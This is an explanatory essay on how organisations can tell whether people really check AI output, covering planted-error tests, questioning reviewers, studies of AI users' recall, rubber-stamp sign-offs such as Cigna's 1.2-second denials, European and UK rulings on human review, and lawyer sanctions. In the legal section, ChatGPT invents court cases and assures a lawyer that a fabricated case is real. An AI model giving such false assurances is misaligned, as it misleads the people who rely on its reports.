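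Screeners look at so many bags that these tests can build up a useful record. If a screener catches 80 of 100 false images, the 95% interval for the true catch rate runs from about 71% to 87%. If the analyst catches four of five planted errors, the observed rate is also 80%, but the interval runs from 28% to over 99%. Supervisors can also compare screeners on the same images, to allow for some images being harder than others.

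The tests may change the behaviour they measure. In laboratory searches, people miss rare targets more often than common ones, and false images make weapons seem less rare. An airport may welcome this, because it wants alert screeners as well as accurate records. But the results then show how screeners perform when they expect to be tested. If the analyst knows that her manager plants errors, she may start looking up every growth rate. That would improve her briefings, but her manager would learn little about the briefings she wrote before she knew.

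### How a test can mislead or do harm

Experiments can overstate or understate how much people check in ordinary work. Zheng and colleagues didn't mention errors, but they told participants to compare each recommendation with the requirements and promised a bonus for careful answers. This may have led participants to check more than office workers, who rarely receive such instructions with each draft. The doctors in Biro and colleagues' study knew that no real patient would read their replies, and might have taken more care with replies to real patients.

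The number of planted errors also affects what a missed error shows. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, the chatbot was wrong about half the time, but participants had no reason to expect that at the start. Someone who knew from experience that chatbots usually solve such puzzles might have had a good reason to follow it. A manager has the same problem if he plants a wrong founding year in the supplier briefing, because the analyst may sensibly leave that claim unchecked. Missing the error would not show that she accepts outputs uncritically. He should plant errors only in claims that are worth her time to check.

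If the manager plants too many errors, the employee may conclude that the AI system is much less accurate than it is. She might then waste hours checking trivial claims or stop using a system that would have helped her. When she discovers the deception, she may resent it and wonder which of his other documents contain planted errors.

The most serious risk is that someone relies on a planted error. A false gun appears only on the screener's display, and the software reveals it within seconds, but an analyst can forward a document containing a false growth rate to anyone. Suppose a firm plants one error in each of 200 drafts a year, its staff miss half of them, and its procedure for removing the missed ones fails 2% of the time. Two planted errors a year would then reach people who rely on them.

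A firm could copy the airports' method by having its software show the wrong figure only while someone is reviewing the draft, and restore the right one before the document can leave the system. Without such software, it is safer to plant errors in practice drafts, as Biro and colleagues did with fictitious patients. Staff may take practice drafts less seriously, but the errors won't affect real decisions, such as which supplier to buy from.

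## What can be learned by questioning the person?

The manager could ask the analyst whether she checked the growth rate. This takes a few seconds and, unlike planting errors, puts no false figures into a briefing. Her answer would be weak evidence, because people who skip a check have a reason to say they did it, and some sincerely believe they did. He would learn more by asking how she checked the figure, because describing a check that never happened is harder than claiming to have done one.

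### What people say about their own checking

In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about how they use ChatGPT and similar systems. Of the 187 who used them, 38% said they always verify the output, 51% said they verify it selectively, and 11% said they never do.

Some of those who said "always" also admitted relying on AI-written summaries without checking them. They weren't necessarily lying, since they may think verification applies to facts and not to summaries. Another respondent checked only answers that seemed "wrong or unclear". Someone with that habit would not check the analyst's 12%, because it looks plausible.

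Ryser and colleagues' results may be consistent with a survey they cite by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, although that survey seems to show much less checking. It found that 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it. In Ryser and colleagues' own survey, 62% of people left at least some output unchecked, counting both those who check selectively and those who never check.

Ryser and colleagues call for researchers to compare such answers with chat logs. The medical-question experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues allowed this kind of comparison, and people reported more searching than the logs showed.

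The analyst's manager would therefore learn little from a simple "yes". Suppose 98% of analysts who checked would say "yes", and so would 70% of those who didn't. A "yes" is then only 1.4 times as likely from someone who checked, which raises the probability that she checked from 50% to 58%. A "no" is 15 times as likely from someone who didn't check, which raises the probability that she didn't from 50% to 94%. She is more likely to answer "no" honestly if admitting to an unchecked claim has few bad consequences for her.

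### Does a questionnaire predict checking?

Lau and colleagues built a questionnaire about how much people verify AI output, how much they want to understand AI systems, and how much they reflect on the wider effects of relying on them. To test whether scores predict behaviour, they had 191 people judge 12 statements from a chatbot, half of them false. Six statements came with a link to a page containing relevant evidence. The other six had no link, a broken link or a link to an irrelevant page.

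People with higher scores judged more statements correctly, but the score accounted for only 6% of the variation in accuracy. If you picked two participants at random, the one with the higher score would be more accurate about 58% of the time, assuming both measures follow bell curves. The researchers measured checking only by asking participants about it afterwards, and the score accounted for 2% of the variation in how much checking they reported.

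High scorers' advantage on statements with a useful link, where a check took one click, was small enough to be due to chance (p = .12). If their accuracy came from checking, that advantage should have been clear. The verification items alone did predict accuracy on these statements, but explained only 3% of the variation. The full score was a better predictor on statements without a useful link. Lau and colleagues think high scorers looked for evidence elsewhere, even though the instructions said they didn't need to. High scorers may also have known more about the topics to begin with, which the study did not measure.

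Scores also changed when people retook the questionnaire after two weeks, with a correlation of 0.65 between the first and second scores. A manager can infer very little from the analyst's score alone about whether she looked up one growth rate.

### Questions that separate a checker from a reader

If the manager asks why the supplier's revenue grew, the analyst can answer by reading or remembering the briefing. Answering questions about the check itself requires information that the briefing doesn't contain.

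| The manager asks | An answer that suggests she checked | An answer open to anyone who read the draft |
|---|---|---|
| How did you test the growth rate? | "I compared this year's revenue with last year's in the income statement." | "It comes from the annual report." |
| What would have shown it was wrong? | "A different result, or finding that the figures were for the parent company." | "If sales had been bad." |
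| What did you change, and why? | "The draft said 12%, but the accounts give 2%." | "I shortened the introduction." |
| What are you still unsure about? | "I couldn't confirm when the copper contract expires." | "AI can always make mistakes." |

The manager can make the first question harder to bluff by asking for a detail he can confirm, such as last year's revenue. The researchers in the control-room experiments similarly asked students how the critical readings compared. An analyst who opened the report just to find a page number would struggle to answer the second question.

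The questioner can check the person's account of what they changed in the AI's draft against the document's version history. If the draft was right from the start, the questioner should not hold an answer of "nothing" against them.

The last question can reveal whether she had a good reason for leaving a claim unchecked, which no log records. If she says she left the founding year unchecked because nothing depends on it, she has given a good reason. She could have made it up on the spot, but he can still judge it on its merits.

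People forget, so the questioner should ask soon. Suppose that on the same day, 70% of analysts who checked the growth rate can roughly recall last year's revenue, compared with 5% of those who didn't. A correct answer is then 14 times as likely from an analyst who checked, so it raises the probability that the analyst checked from 50% to 93%. Failing to recall the figure lowers that probability to 24%. If only 30% of those who checked still remember the figure a month later, failing to recall it then lowers the probability only to 42%.

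### What AI users can recall and explain

People who let an AI system do their work often know less about that work afterwards. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a package of Python code for running several tasks at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with it. Half worked alone, and half had a chatbot that could produce complete, correct code for both programs. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI.

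The group with the chatbot scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (p = .01) and did not finish significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, perhaps because the people without AI had run into more errors and fixed them on their own.

From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted 24 of the 26 AI users by how they had used the chatbot.

| What they did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
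|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed everything over | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Kept asking the AI to fix or verify their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

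The first and fourth groups both had the AI write their code, so a manager who saw only the programs would have struggled to tell them apart. Their quiz scores differed clearly, but one group had two people and the other had four, so a single unusual person could account for much of the difference.

The four people in the last row asked for the most checking and knew the least afterwards, so using such a quiz to find out who checked can be misleading. They asked the same system that was helping them write the code, so their checks were not independent. But every AI user finished the second program, and running a program tests whether it works even if its author can't explain it.

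In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Goedecke accepts that people learn less when they hand a task to AI but doubts the finding about speed. About half of the AI users spent most of their time retyping the chatbot's code by hand, and without them the AI group would have been 25% faster. The retypers scored no better on the quiz than people who pasted. Goedecke also points out that GPT-4o, the model behind the chatbot, was already old and that participants had no incentive to learn Trio. They earned a flat fee and were told to finish as fast as they could, so people who expect to maintain their code might remember more.

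In the best-known study of recall, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), 54 people, mostly Boston-area university students, wrote short essays. One group of 18 used ChatGPT, another used a search engine without AI answers, and a third used neither. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users had trouble quoting any sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with two in each of the other groups. None of the ChatGPT users quoted a sentence correctly.

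The difference between the groups shrank once people knew the question was coming. In the second session, 14 of the 18 ChatGPT users quoted a sentence correctly, compared with 16 in each of the other groups. In the third, 12 ChatGPT users did, while the other groups stayed at 16. A manager who asks the same question after every briefing will probably learn much less from it by the second time.

In a comment on the essay study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that its design needed about 159 participants. They also doubt that reciting one sentence shows understanding, particularly if ChatGPT's sentences were more complex and so harder to memorise. The interviewers also asked people to summarise their main arguments, which would have been a better test, but the study reports no results for that question.

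The search-engine group could quote as well as the people who had no help, so difficulty quoting seems to come from not having composed the sentences. It tells the manager little about checking, since an analyst who compares every figure in an AI draft with the accounts may not be able to quote any of its sentences either. TraceMind's test, in which people only had to recognise what their own text said, doesn't depend on exact wording, but it still measures reading rather than checking.

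### Conferences that ask authors to explain themselves

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now requires authors to explain their papers on video. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools let people make progress on important open problems without understanding them. The organisers worry that such authors will be unable to answer basic questions when they give talks at the 2027 conference.

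STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for a 20- to 30-minute video on the problem, the main results, the ideas behind the proofs and the difficulties the authors overcame. At least one author must present and be visible. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but not to generate the presentation. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

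For a conference of this size, videos are less work than interviews, which would also need scheduling. STOC lists 1,665 submissions. Watching every video once would take 555 to 833 hours, or about six to eight hours for each of the 99 programme committee members.

Viewers cannot interrupt a STOC author's video to ask what would have shown a lemma to be false. The presenter chooses what to explain and can record it again after a bad start. Only one author has to appear, so the video doesn't show whether the others understand the paper. Videos were due two weeks after papers, which gave authors time to study a proof they had not understood when they submitted it. STOC calls the video policy an experiment, and it will not tell authors its decisions until February 2027.

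Hiring committees have a similar problem with candidates' publications. *Let's Bring Back the Quodlibet* (Leef, 2026) argues that universities should give academic candidates an oral examination instead of relying on written work. In the medieval quodlibet, the audience could ask any question, which made answers hard to prepare.

In *greCAPTCHA* (2026), Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues tried to automate such an examination. An author uploads a paper and states which parts they contributed. The software writes questions about those parts, the author answers them under supervision, and the software scores the answers. In a trial with 31 researchers, a randomly chosen exam on someone's own paper scored higher than a randomly chosen exam on another person's paper about 90% of the time.

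Telling authors from strangers is easier than what an editor would have to do, which is tell an author who carefully checked an AI-written draft from one who merely read it several times. Both know the paper far better than a stranger does. Payan and colleagues say they measure "capacity to verify", the knowledge and reasoning a person needs to assess the work critically, but someone can have that capacity and not use it.

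### Asking programmers about their code

Software projects can question contributors while reviewing their work. LLVM, a widely used collection of tools for building compilers, lets contributors use AI but expects them to review the output themselves and be able to answer questions about it. A reviewer may ask why a function treats an empty list as a special case. But the exchange is usually in writing, so the contributor can pass the question to the AI system that wrote the function.

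Asking someone to change an AI output is often a better test than asking them to explain it. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a study of AI-assisted programming, measures developers' understanding partly by whether they can modify or explain generated code. A reviewer can watch a contributor make a small, unexpected change, see whether they know where to make it, and then run the result. This works even if the contributor is bad at explaining code.

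A project may want contributors to understand code that has passed every test, because somebody will have to repair or extend it later. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes the researcher Storey's use of "cognitive debt" to mean a team's gradual loss of shared understanding of its own system. A contributor who can't answer questions about the code has added to that debt, even if the code is correct.

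### What an oral examination costs

Oral examinations take time in proportion to the number of people examined. A lecturer who spends 15 minutes with each of 200 students needs 50 hours. Adding a second examiner to make the marks more reliable doubles the staff time.

A short examination is also a small sample. Suppose the analyst checked seven of the briefing's ten claims, and the manager asks about three chosen at random. Even if he can always tell from her answers whether she checked a claim, there is a 29% chance that he asks only about claims she checked. With five questions, the chance falls to 8%.

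Good questions also take work to write. Shen and Tamkin went through five versions of their quiz. In one pilot, they saw participants scroll between questions and use code in one to guess the answer to another. The manager could make the same mistake by mentioning last year's revenue in one question and asking for the growth rate in the next.

If a claim takes five minutes to look up, as a single growth rate might, a reviewer may do better to check it directly, since questioning the person properly would take about as long. Questioning is more worthwhile when the work would take days to check, or when the reviewer wants to know how far to trust the parts they won't look at.

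### Understanding without checking, and checking without understanding

An analyst with ten years' experience could explain what 12% growth would mean for the purchase, how suppliers report revenue and which mistakes are common, without having looked up the figure. A good explanation is therefore weaker evidence from an expert than from a beginner, who may have had to learn those things by doing the check. (Some experts do verify a figure from memory, but then they should be able to say what they remembered.)

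People can also verify what they can't explain. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof had a Lean certificate, but that people understood almost none of the new proofs yet. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward proving the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. Someone who verified the proof by running its certificate through the proof checker Lean might still be unable to answer any question about why the theorem is true.

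*Verification Is Not Knowledge* (Hullman, 2026) describes a disagreement about how much this matters. The mathematician Terence Tao asked how comfortable people would be with an AI-generated cancer treatment that had a formal certificate and had passed a phase 3 trial, if nobody understood how the AI had found it. Critics replied that a patient with advanced cancer would of course welcome it. The manager is more like the patient, because he mainly needs the growth rate to be right. STOC has more reason to insist on understanding, because people go to its talks to learn ideas they can use.

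### Rehearsed answers

The analyst could also submit the briefing unchecked and prepare for questions later. The two programmers who had the chatbot explain its code did very well on the quiz, so a few minutes of asking a chatbot follow-up questions may be enough to gain a convincing understanding of a short piece of work. That understanding is real, and a conference that wants good talks may not care when the author gained it. But the manager wants to know whether the analyst had verified the figure when she submitted the briefing.

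A chatbot could help the person invent a plausible account of a check. If she says she corrected a figure on Tuesday afternoon, the questioner can check her claim against the version history. Asking without notice also helps, as the essay study suggests, but a person who is questioned often will come to expect it.

A person questioned remotely can get help during the interview. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% still did despite explicit warnings, and participants used it for the quiz as well as the programming. Shen and Tamkin solved the problem by moving to another recruitment platform, where they could record screens. An employer could also record screens, but that would turn an informal conversation into a supervised test.

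### Nerves, language and fairness

Some people who checked will answer badly because they are nervous or speaking a second language. Suppose 90% of relaxed analysts who checked can give a satisfactory account, compared with 50% of nervous analysts who checked and 20% of all analysts who didn't. A poor answer is then 8 times as likely from a relaxed analyst who didn't check as from one who did, but only 1.6 times as likely when the analyst is nervous. If the probability that an analyst didn't check starts at 50%, a poor answer raises it to 89% for a relaxed analyst and 62% for a nervous one. A manager who treats the two alike will wrongly blame more of the nervous analysts.

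Confident speakers can seem to have verified an output when they haven't, because a smooth explanation can impress a listener for the same reasons that smooth prose impresses a reader. A manager who scores delivery is therefore judging fluency again, which the questioning was meant to avoid.

STOC's instructions deal with some of this by telling reviewers to ignore production quality and accepting a simple recording of someone talking over slides. Authors can record at their own pace, which helps nervous speakers but also makes rehearsal easier. According to its call for papers, STOC will also consider requests for exceptions. But reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, so an author who understands a proof but speaks haltingly is still at risk. The organizers can reply that someone will have to present the paper in June anyway, but an employer usually can't say the same about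 a briefing.

If the manager questions only people whose writing sounds like AI, he will repeat the mistakes of AI detectors and put more pressure on some careful writers than on others. Choosing briefings at random and asking everyone the same kinds of question would be fairer, and would give him a record of how people who did check tend to answer.

He can also rely less on speech. He could let the analyst answer in writing while he is in the room, or ask her to open the annual report and point to the two revenue figures behind the growth rate. Pointing takes few words in any language. If she used the figures that morning, she will probably find them quickly, though someone good at reading accounts may do so without having seen them before. If the briefing still says 12%, they will find the error together.

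## When does an official sign-off count as real human review?

Many organisations require a person to approve an AI system's output before anyone acts on it. The approval may be a signature, a ticked box or a logged click, and it doesn't show that the person examined anything. If the analyst's manager has to sign every briefing before it goes to the head of purchasing, he will sign hers whether or not he has compared the growth rate with the annual report, so his signature has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

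Legal rights, professional duties and contractual promises can depend on whether the review was real. Under European data protection law, a rejected loan applicant has extra rights if a computer made the decision alone. An American lawyer who signs a brief certifies that they have looked into the law behind it. Some health insurance plans promise that a doctor will decide whether a treatment was medically necessary. The organisation that would save money by skipping the review usually also keeps the only record of it.

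### Cigna and the 1.2 seconds

In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, an investigation of a large US health insurer. Cigna's system, PxDx, compared the code for a test or treatment with the diagnoses the company would pay for. When the codes didn't match, a company doctor signed the denial. According to internal records the reporters obtained, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor described submitting denials 50 at a time.

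At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take 100 hours. Five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours, or roughly 80 doctors working full time for the two months. At that average, doctors could not have read most of the files. They may still have read some, since a doctor who spent two minutes on one claim in a hundred and no time on the other 99 would also average 1.2 seconds.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was not AI but a simple sorting tool that checked the codes on common, low-cost procedures and helped it pay doctors faster. It also said the review happened after treatment, so nobody went without care because of it, and that patients and doctors could appeal.

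Part of this reply is an argument that reliance is justified, because a doctor may add little by reading the file if the list of diagnoses is sound. That would be a reason not to examine the claims, but it isn't evidence that anyone did, and it doesn't excuse the company if it had promised its customers a doctor's judgement.

In July 2023, policyholders sued in California (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*), alleging that Cigna had let the system make decisions that their plans reserved for a medical director. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd dismissed some legal claims and let others proceed. A court at that stage assumes the alleged facts are true, so the judge did not decide how the doctors had reviewed the insurance claims.

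### What a low overturn rate means

The overturn rate is the share of a system's recommendations that reviewers reject. The Dutch Data Protection Authority suggests tracking it as a simple way to monitor human review, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions*. But a low rate can mean either that a careful reviewer is checking an accurate system or that a careless reviewer is approving a bad one. The example below compares two invented offices that each handle 10,000 cases.

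| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 200 | 2,000 |
| How the reviewer works | Examines every case and catches 80% of errors | Examines 8% of cases and stamps the rest |
| Errors overturned | 160 | 160 |
| Overturn rate | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Errors left among the 9,840 approvals | 40 | 1,840 |
| Errors expected in a random sample of 500 approvals | 2 | 93 |

The last row distinguishes the two offices. Even a sample of 50 approvals would probably be enough to tell them apart, since it would contain about nine errors in office B and usually none in office A. The person who re-examines the sample should decide each case from the underlying facts before seeing what the system recommended or what the first reviewer did. Otherwise, the second reviewer may also approve cases without checking them.

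The sample should also include overturned cases. A reviewer who knows that the boss watches the overturn rate could reject one case in sixty at random. In office A, that would produce nearly the same rate as careful review, but only about 3 of the roughly 160 rejections would be correct.

Appeals are a poor substitute for a random sample, because the people who appeal may have stronger cases, more time or better advice than those who don't. Many people never appeal. ProPublica reported that Cigna expected about 5% of patients to challenge a denial for one kind of test.

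Sampling is a weaker test of the reviewer when the system is very accurate. If a re-examination of 500 approvals finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, but the system may also have made so few errors that the reviewer had almost nothing to catch. The organisation then has good evidence that its decisions are sound. To learn whether the reviewer would notice a bad one, it would need something like the planted errors that most of the doctors reviewing AI-drafted patient messages missed.

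### Facts, authority and reasons

A reviewer who sees only a score has nothing to check it against. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) is a guide for organisations that have people review algorithms' decisions. In one of its examples, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late. A reviewer who can also see that the worker had a dentist's appointment that day can correct the mistake. In another, a misplaced comma makes an amount look like fraud, but a person who sees the original entry would quickly recognise the typing error.

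The reviewer must also be free to disagree. The guide describes an insurance intermediary who tells reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often, which leaves them little real power to overturn a denial. Pressure can also be subtler. An interviewer who thinks a candidate lacks leadership qualities may begin to doubt that judgement when software has scored the candidate 9, because a number is easier to defend than an impression.

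Checking whether a reviewer had time, access and authority is most useful for showing that no real review took place. A reviewer who lacked any of them probably couldn't have tested the decision, but one who had all three may still have approved it without reading it.

Recorded reasons are better evidence of what the reviewer did, provided they are specific. "Not medically necessary" fits every denial made on that ground. A note that the referral letter mentions two fainting episodes missing from the billing codes suggests that someone opened the letter. The note is weaker evidence if an AI system with access to the file drafted it, so an organisation should record who wrote the reasons and when. A reason that the reviewer wrote before seeing the system's recommendation is stronger evidence.

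### Uber, Ola and European data protection law

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, protects people from decisions based solely on automated processing when those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions that include explicit consent. A company can't avoid the article just by having an employee click "approve". European regulators' guidelines, which the Dutch authority quotes, require oversight that is "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

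Two Dutch courts reached different conclusions about what Uber had to show. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. It said software flagged the suspected fraud, a specialised team then investigated, and two employees had to agree before a driver lost the account. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports that the court accepted this explanation in 2021 as showing meaningful human intervention.

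In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal wanted evidence about the individual drivers. Uber's protocols required staff to analyse facts beyond the software's output, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. But for three of the four drivers, Uber did not show how its employees had influenced the decision, and the court saw no sign that anyone had contacted the drivers or heard their side. Uber also gave no examples or figures for cases in which staff had talked to a blocked driver before deciding whether to make the block permanent. The court found that Uber had not shown the review to be much more than "a purely symbolic act", in the words of WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*.

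The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed the driver before the deactivation, which made real human intervention plausible enough for the court. An interview is better evidence than a protocol because the reviewer may hear something that isn't in the software's data. It still doesn't prove that the interviewer was willing to change the outcome.

The same court ruled that day on a case against Ola, another ride-hailing company. According to WageIndicator, the drivers wanted information about Ola's fraud probability score, its earning profiles and how it allocated rides. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, which covers both the Uber and Ola rulings, legal researcher Metikoš (2023) explains that the court largely granted the drivers' requests. The court held that companies must disclose which factors went into a decision and how much weight they had, in enough detail for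 a driver to understand the reasons. Trade secrets did not justify withholding everything. Uber did not fully comply, and in October 2023 a court imposed a penalty of €584,000, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*.

But the court limited this right to solely automated decisions. Metikoš objects that people also need an explanation when an algorithm played a crucial part but a person took the final step, and notes that Austria's regulator had taken this broader view in 2020. The narrow reading gives companies a reason to stage a human review, because they have less to explain if a court accepts the review as real.

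In its December 2023 *Schufa* ruling on credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for a sign-off to count as human review. According to a Dutch government letter to parliament, the ruling means that a decision counts as automated if it depends mainly on an automatically generated score, even when a person formally makes it.

Uber's largest penalty concerned decisions that no person reviewed. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined it €824.99 million over driver deactivations between 2018 and 2022. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint, cites a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber deactivated drivers temporarily for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber denies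 ever automating permanent deactivations and calls the fine disproportionate, partly because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. Uber has appealed, and the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* notes that no court has yet given a final decision.

### The UK's rules since February 2026

Since 5 February 2026, the UK has made it easier for organisations to automate significant decisions. Erskine-Fox describes the change in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* as a move from a general ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. The safeguards include telling people about the decision, letting them respond to and contest it, and providing human intervention if they ask. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

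The new Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance on the change in March. According to *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026), the draft requires a reviewer to step in before the decision takes effect, be able to change it, have suitable training and see the relevant data.

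The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on recruitment, shows how one person can review some decisions and rubber-stamp others. In its example, a hiring manager uses software that rates candidates red, amber or green, and has been trained to review every score. The manager reads the green candidates' answers, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button.

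Most employers the ICO spoke to thought their tools only supported human decisions, but the evidence it saw suggested otherwise. The employers couldn't consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO also doesn't count designing a scoring model as human involvement, because that work happens long before anyone applies.

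An overall overturn rate would mislead here because it would mix the green candidates, whom the manager considers carefully, with the red ones. The employer should re-examine a separate random sample of red candidates. If it doesn't want to pay for real review of all of them, UK law lets it admit that the rejections are automated and apply the safeguards. That seems better for the candidates than a glance that the employer records as a human decision.

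### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI, which includes many systems for hiring and credit scoring. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly, stay alert to the tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or reverse it. The Act also requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

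For some systems that identify people from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 also generally requires at least two competent people to separately verify and confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. Separate checks matter because a second person who sees the first one's approval may simply copy it.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", National Law Review, July 2026). Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, has published a checklist for human intervention. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) recommends it to companies preparing for the Act.

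Most of Article 14 concerns what an overseer is able to do. A bank could meet those requirements with an excellent interface and a well-trained employee who approves everything, so its regulator would still need to sample the decisions to check whether the employee was reviewing them.

### Could the reviewer have found an error?

A court or regulator usually considers a review after something has gone wrong. In *Bias through Verifiability*, Hondrich and Ruschemeier (2023) propose a condition that an organisation could test beforehand. They argue that human involvement can't be meaningful unless the person can verify the system's output. They divide verifiability into three factors. The first is the number of steps needed to check an output. The second is how inclined and able the user is to check it, which depends on things like confidence and tiredness. The third is the setting, including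 time pressure and distractions.

In their view, the weakest factor limits the whole review. A claims office might have clear files and well-trained staff but require each reviewer to finish 240 claims in an eight-hour day, which allows two minutes per claim. If a proper check takes five minutes, a reviewer can check at most 96 of the 240, and better software training won't raise that number. To have every claim properly checked, the office would have to lower the quota or shorten the check.

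Hondrich and Ruschemeier also warn that the factors can interact. They cite studies in which explanations of a system's output made people trust it too much. Accountability can also backfire, because some people respond by checking and others by trying to look good.

Verifiability is only a minimum requirement. The students in the control-room experiments could open every reading they needed, and some still approved a wrong diagnosis after opening them all. The proposal also doesn't set an acceptable number of steps or minutes, so a regulator could not yet apply it as a rule. It can still help an organisation identify sham reviews early. If nobody could find a typical error with the screen, facts and time available, the organisation can conclude, without studying sign-offs, that its reviewers aren't verifying.

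### Lawyers who signed for invented cases

Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a filing certifies that its legal arguments have proper support, to the best of the lawyer's knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". An invented case in the filing is good evidence that nobody made that inquiry, just as a fabricated reference in a research paper is good evidence that nobody checked it.

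In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the best-known early ruling, lawyer Peter LoDuca signed a brief that cited cases that didn't exist. His colleague Steven Schwartz had used ChatGPT for the research. When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, it replied that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis, legal databases his firm had no account with. The court ordered copies of the decisions, and the lawyers filed text that ChatGPT had made up. Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate.

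In *Park v. Kim* (2024), a federal appeals court said that lawyers must at least read the authorities they rely on, and so confirm that those authorities exist and are valid. Later rulings have rejected several substitutes for reading.

Checking an AI's output with a second AI system doesn't count as human review. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California lawyer said he had written the drafts himself, used ChatGPT to improve them, and run them through other AI tools to look for errors. He had not read the final text before filing it. Of the 23 quotations in his opening brief, 21 were invented. The appeals court fined him $10,000 and said lawyers must have "personally read and verified" every citation. It refused to make him pay the other side's legal fees, partly because the opposing lawyers hadn't noticed the invented quotations either.

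Trusting a colleague or client isn't enough for someone who signs a document. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), eight of the nine cases cited in a filing did not exist. The judge fined the lawyer who had drafted it with his firm's AI tool $3,000 and two colleagues who had signed it without checking it $1,000 each. In its joint ruling in *Ayinde* and *Al-Haroun* (2025), the English High Court referred a solicitor to his regulator after he relied on his client's research, in which 18 of 45 authorities did not exist.

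Judges accept some explanations as reducing blame. In *United States v. Cohen* (2024), a lawyer cited three invented cases that his client, Michael Cohen, had got from Google's chatbot. The lawyer believed another lawyer had supplied them. The judge found this negligent but not in bad faith, and imposed no sanction. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case but spared their firm, which had a policy on AI use and had acted reasonably. These explanations help determine who deserves punishment, but they don't show that anyone had checked the citations.

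Two appeals courts have since penalised lawyers partly for how they answered questions about their work. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (February 2026), a court fined a lawyer $2,500 for invented quotations and other errors, and indicated that it would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if the lawyer had been franker. In *Whiting v. City of Athens* (March 2026), another court fined two lawyers $15,000 each after they refused its request to explain how they had checked their citations.

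Judges have signed unchecked text too. In 2025 two federal judges withdrew rulings that contained serious errors. They later told Senator Chuck Grassley that an intern had used ChatGPT for one and a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, for the other. Both drafts were released before the usual review.

### Do certification rules help?

Some judges now require a separate statement about AI. In 2023 Judge Brantley Starr in Texas began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a person had checked any AI-drafted language against print sources or traditional legal databases. The federal appeals court that covers Texas proposed a similar certificate that year but dropped it in 2024, and later decided *Fletcher* without such a requirement. The judges in *Park v. Kim* thought lawyers needed no special rule to know that their filings must be accurate.

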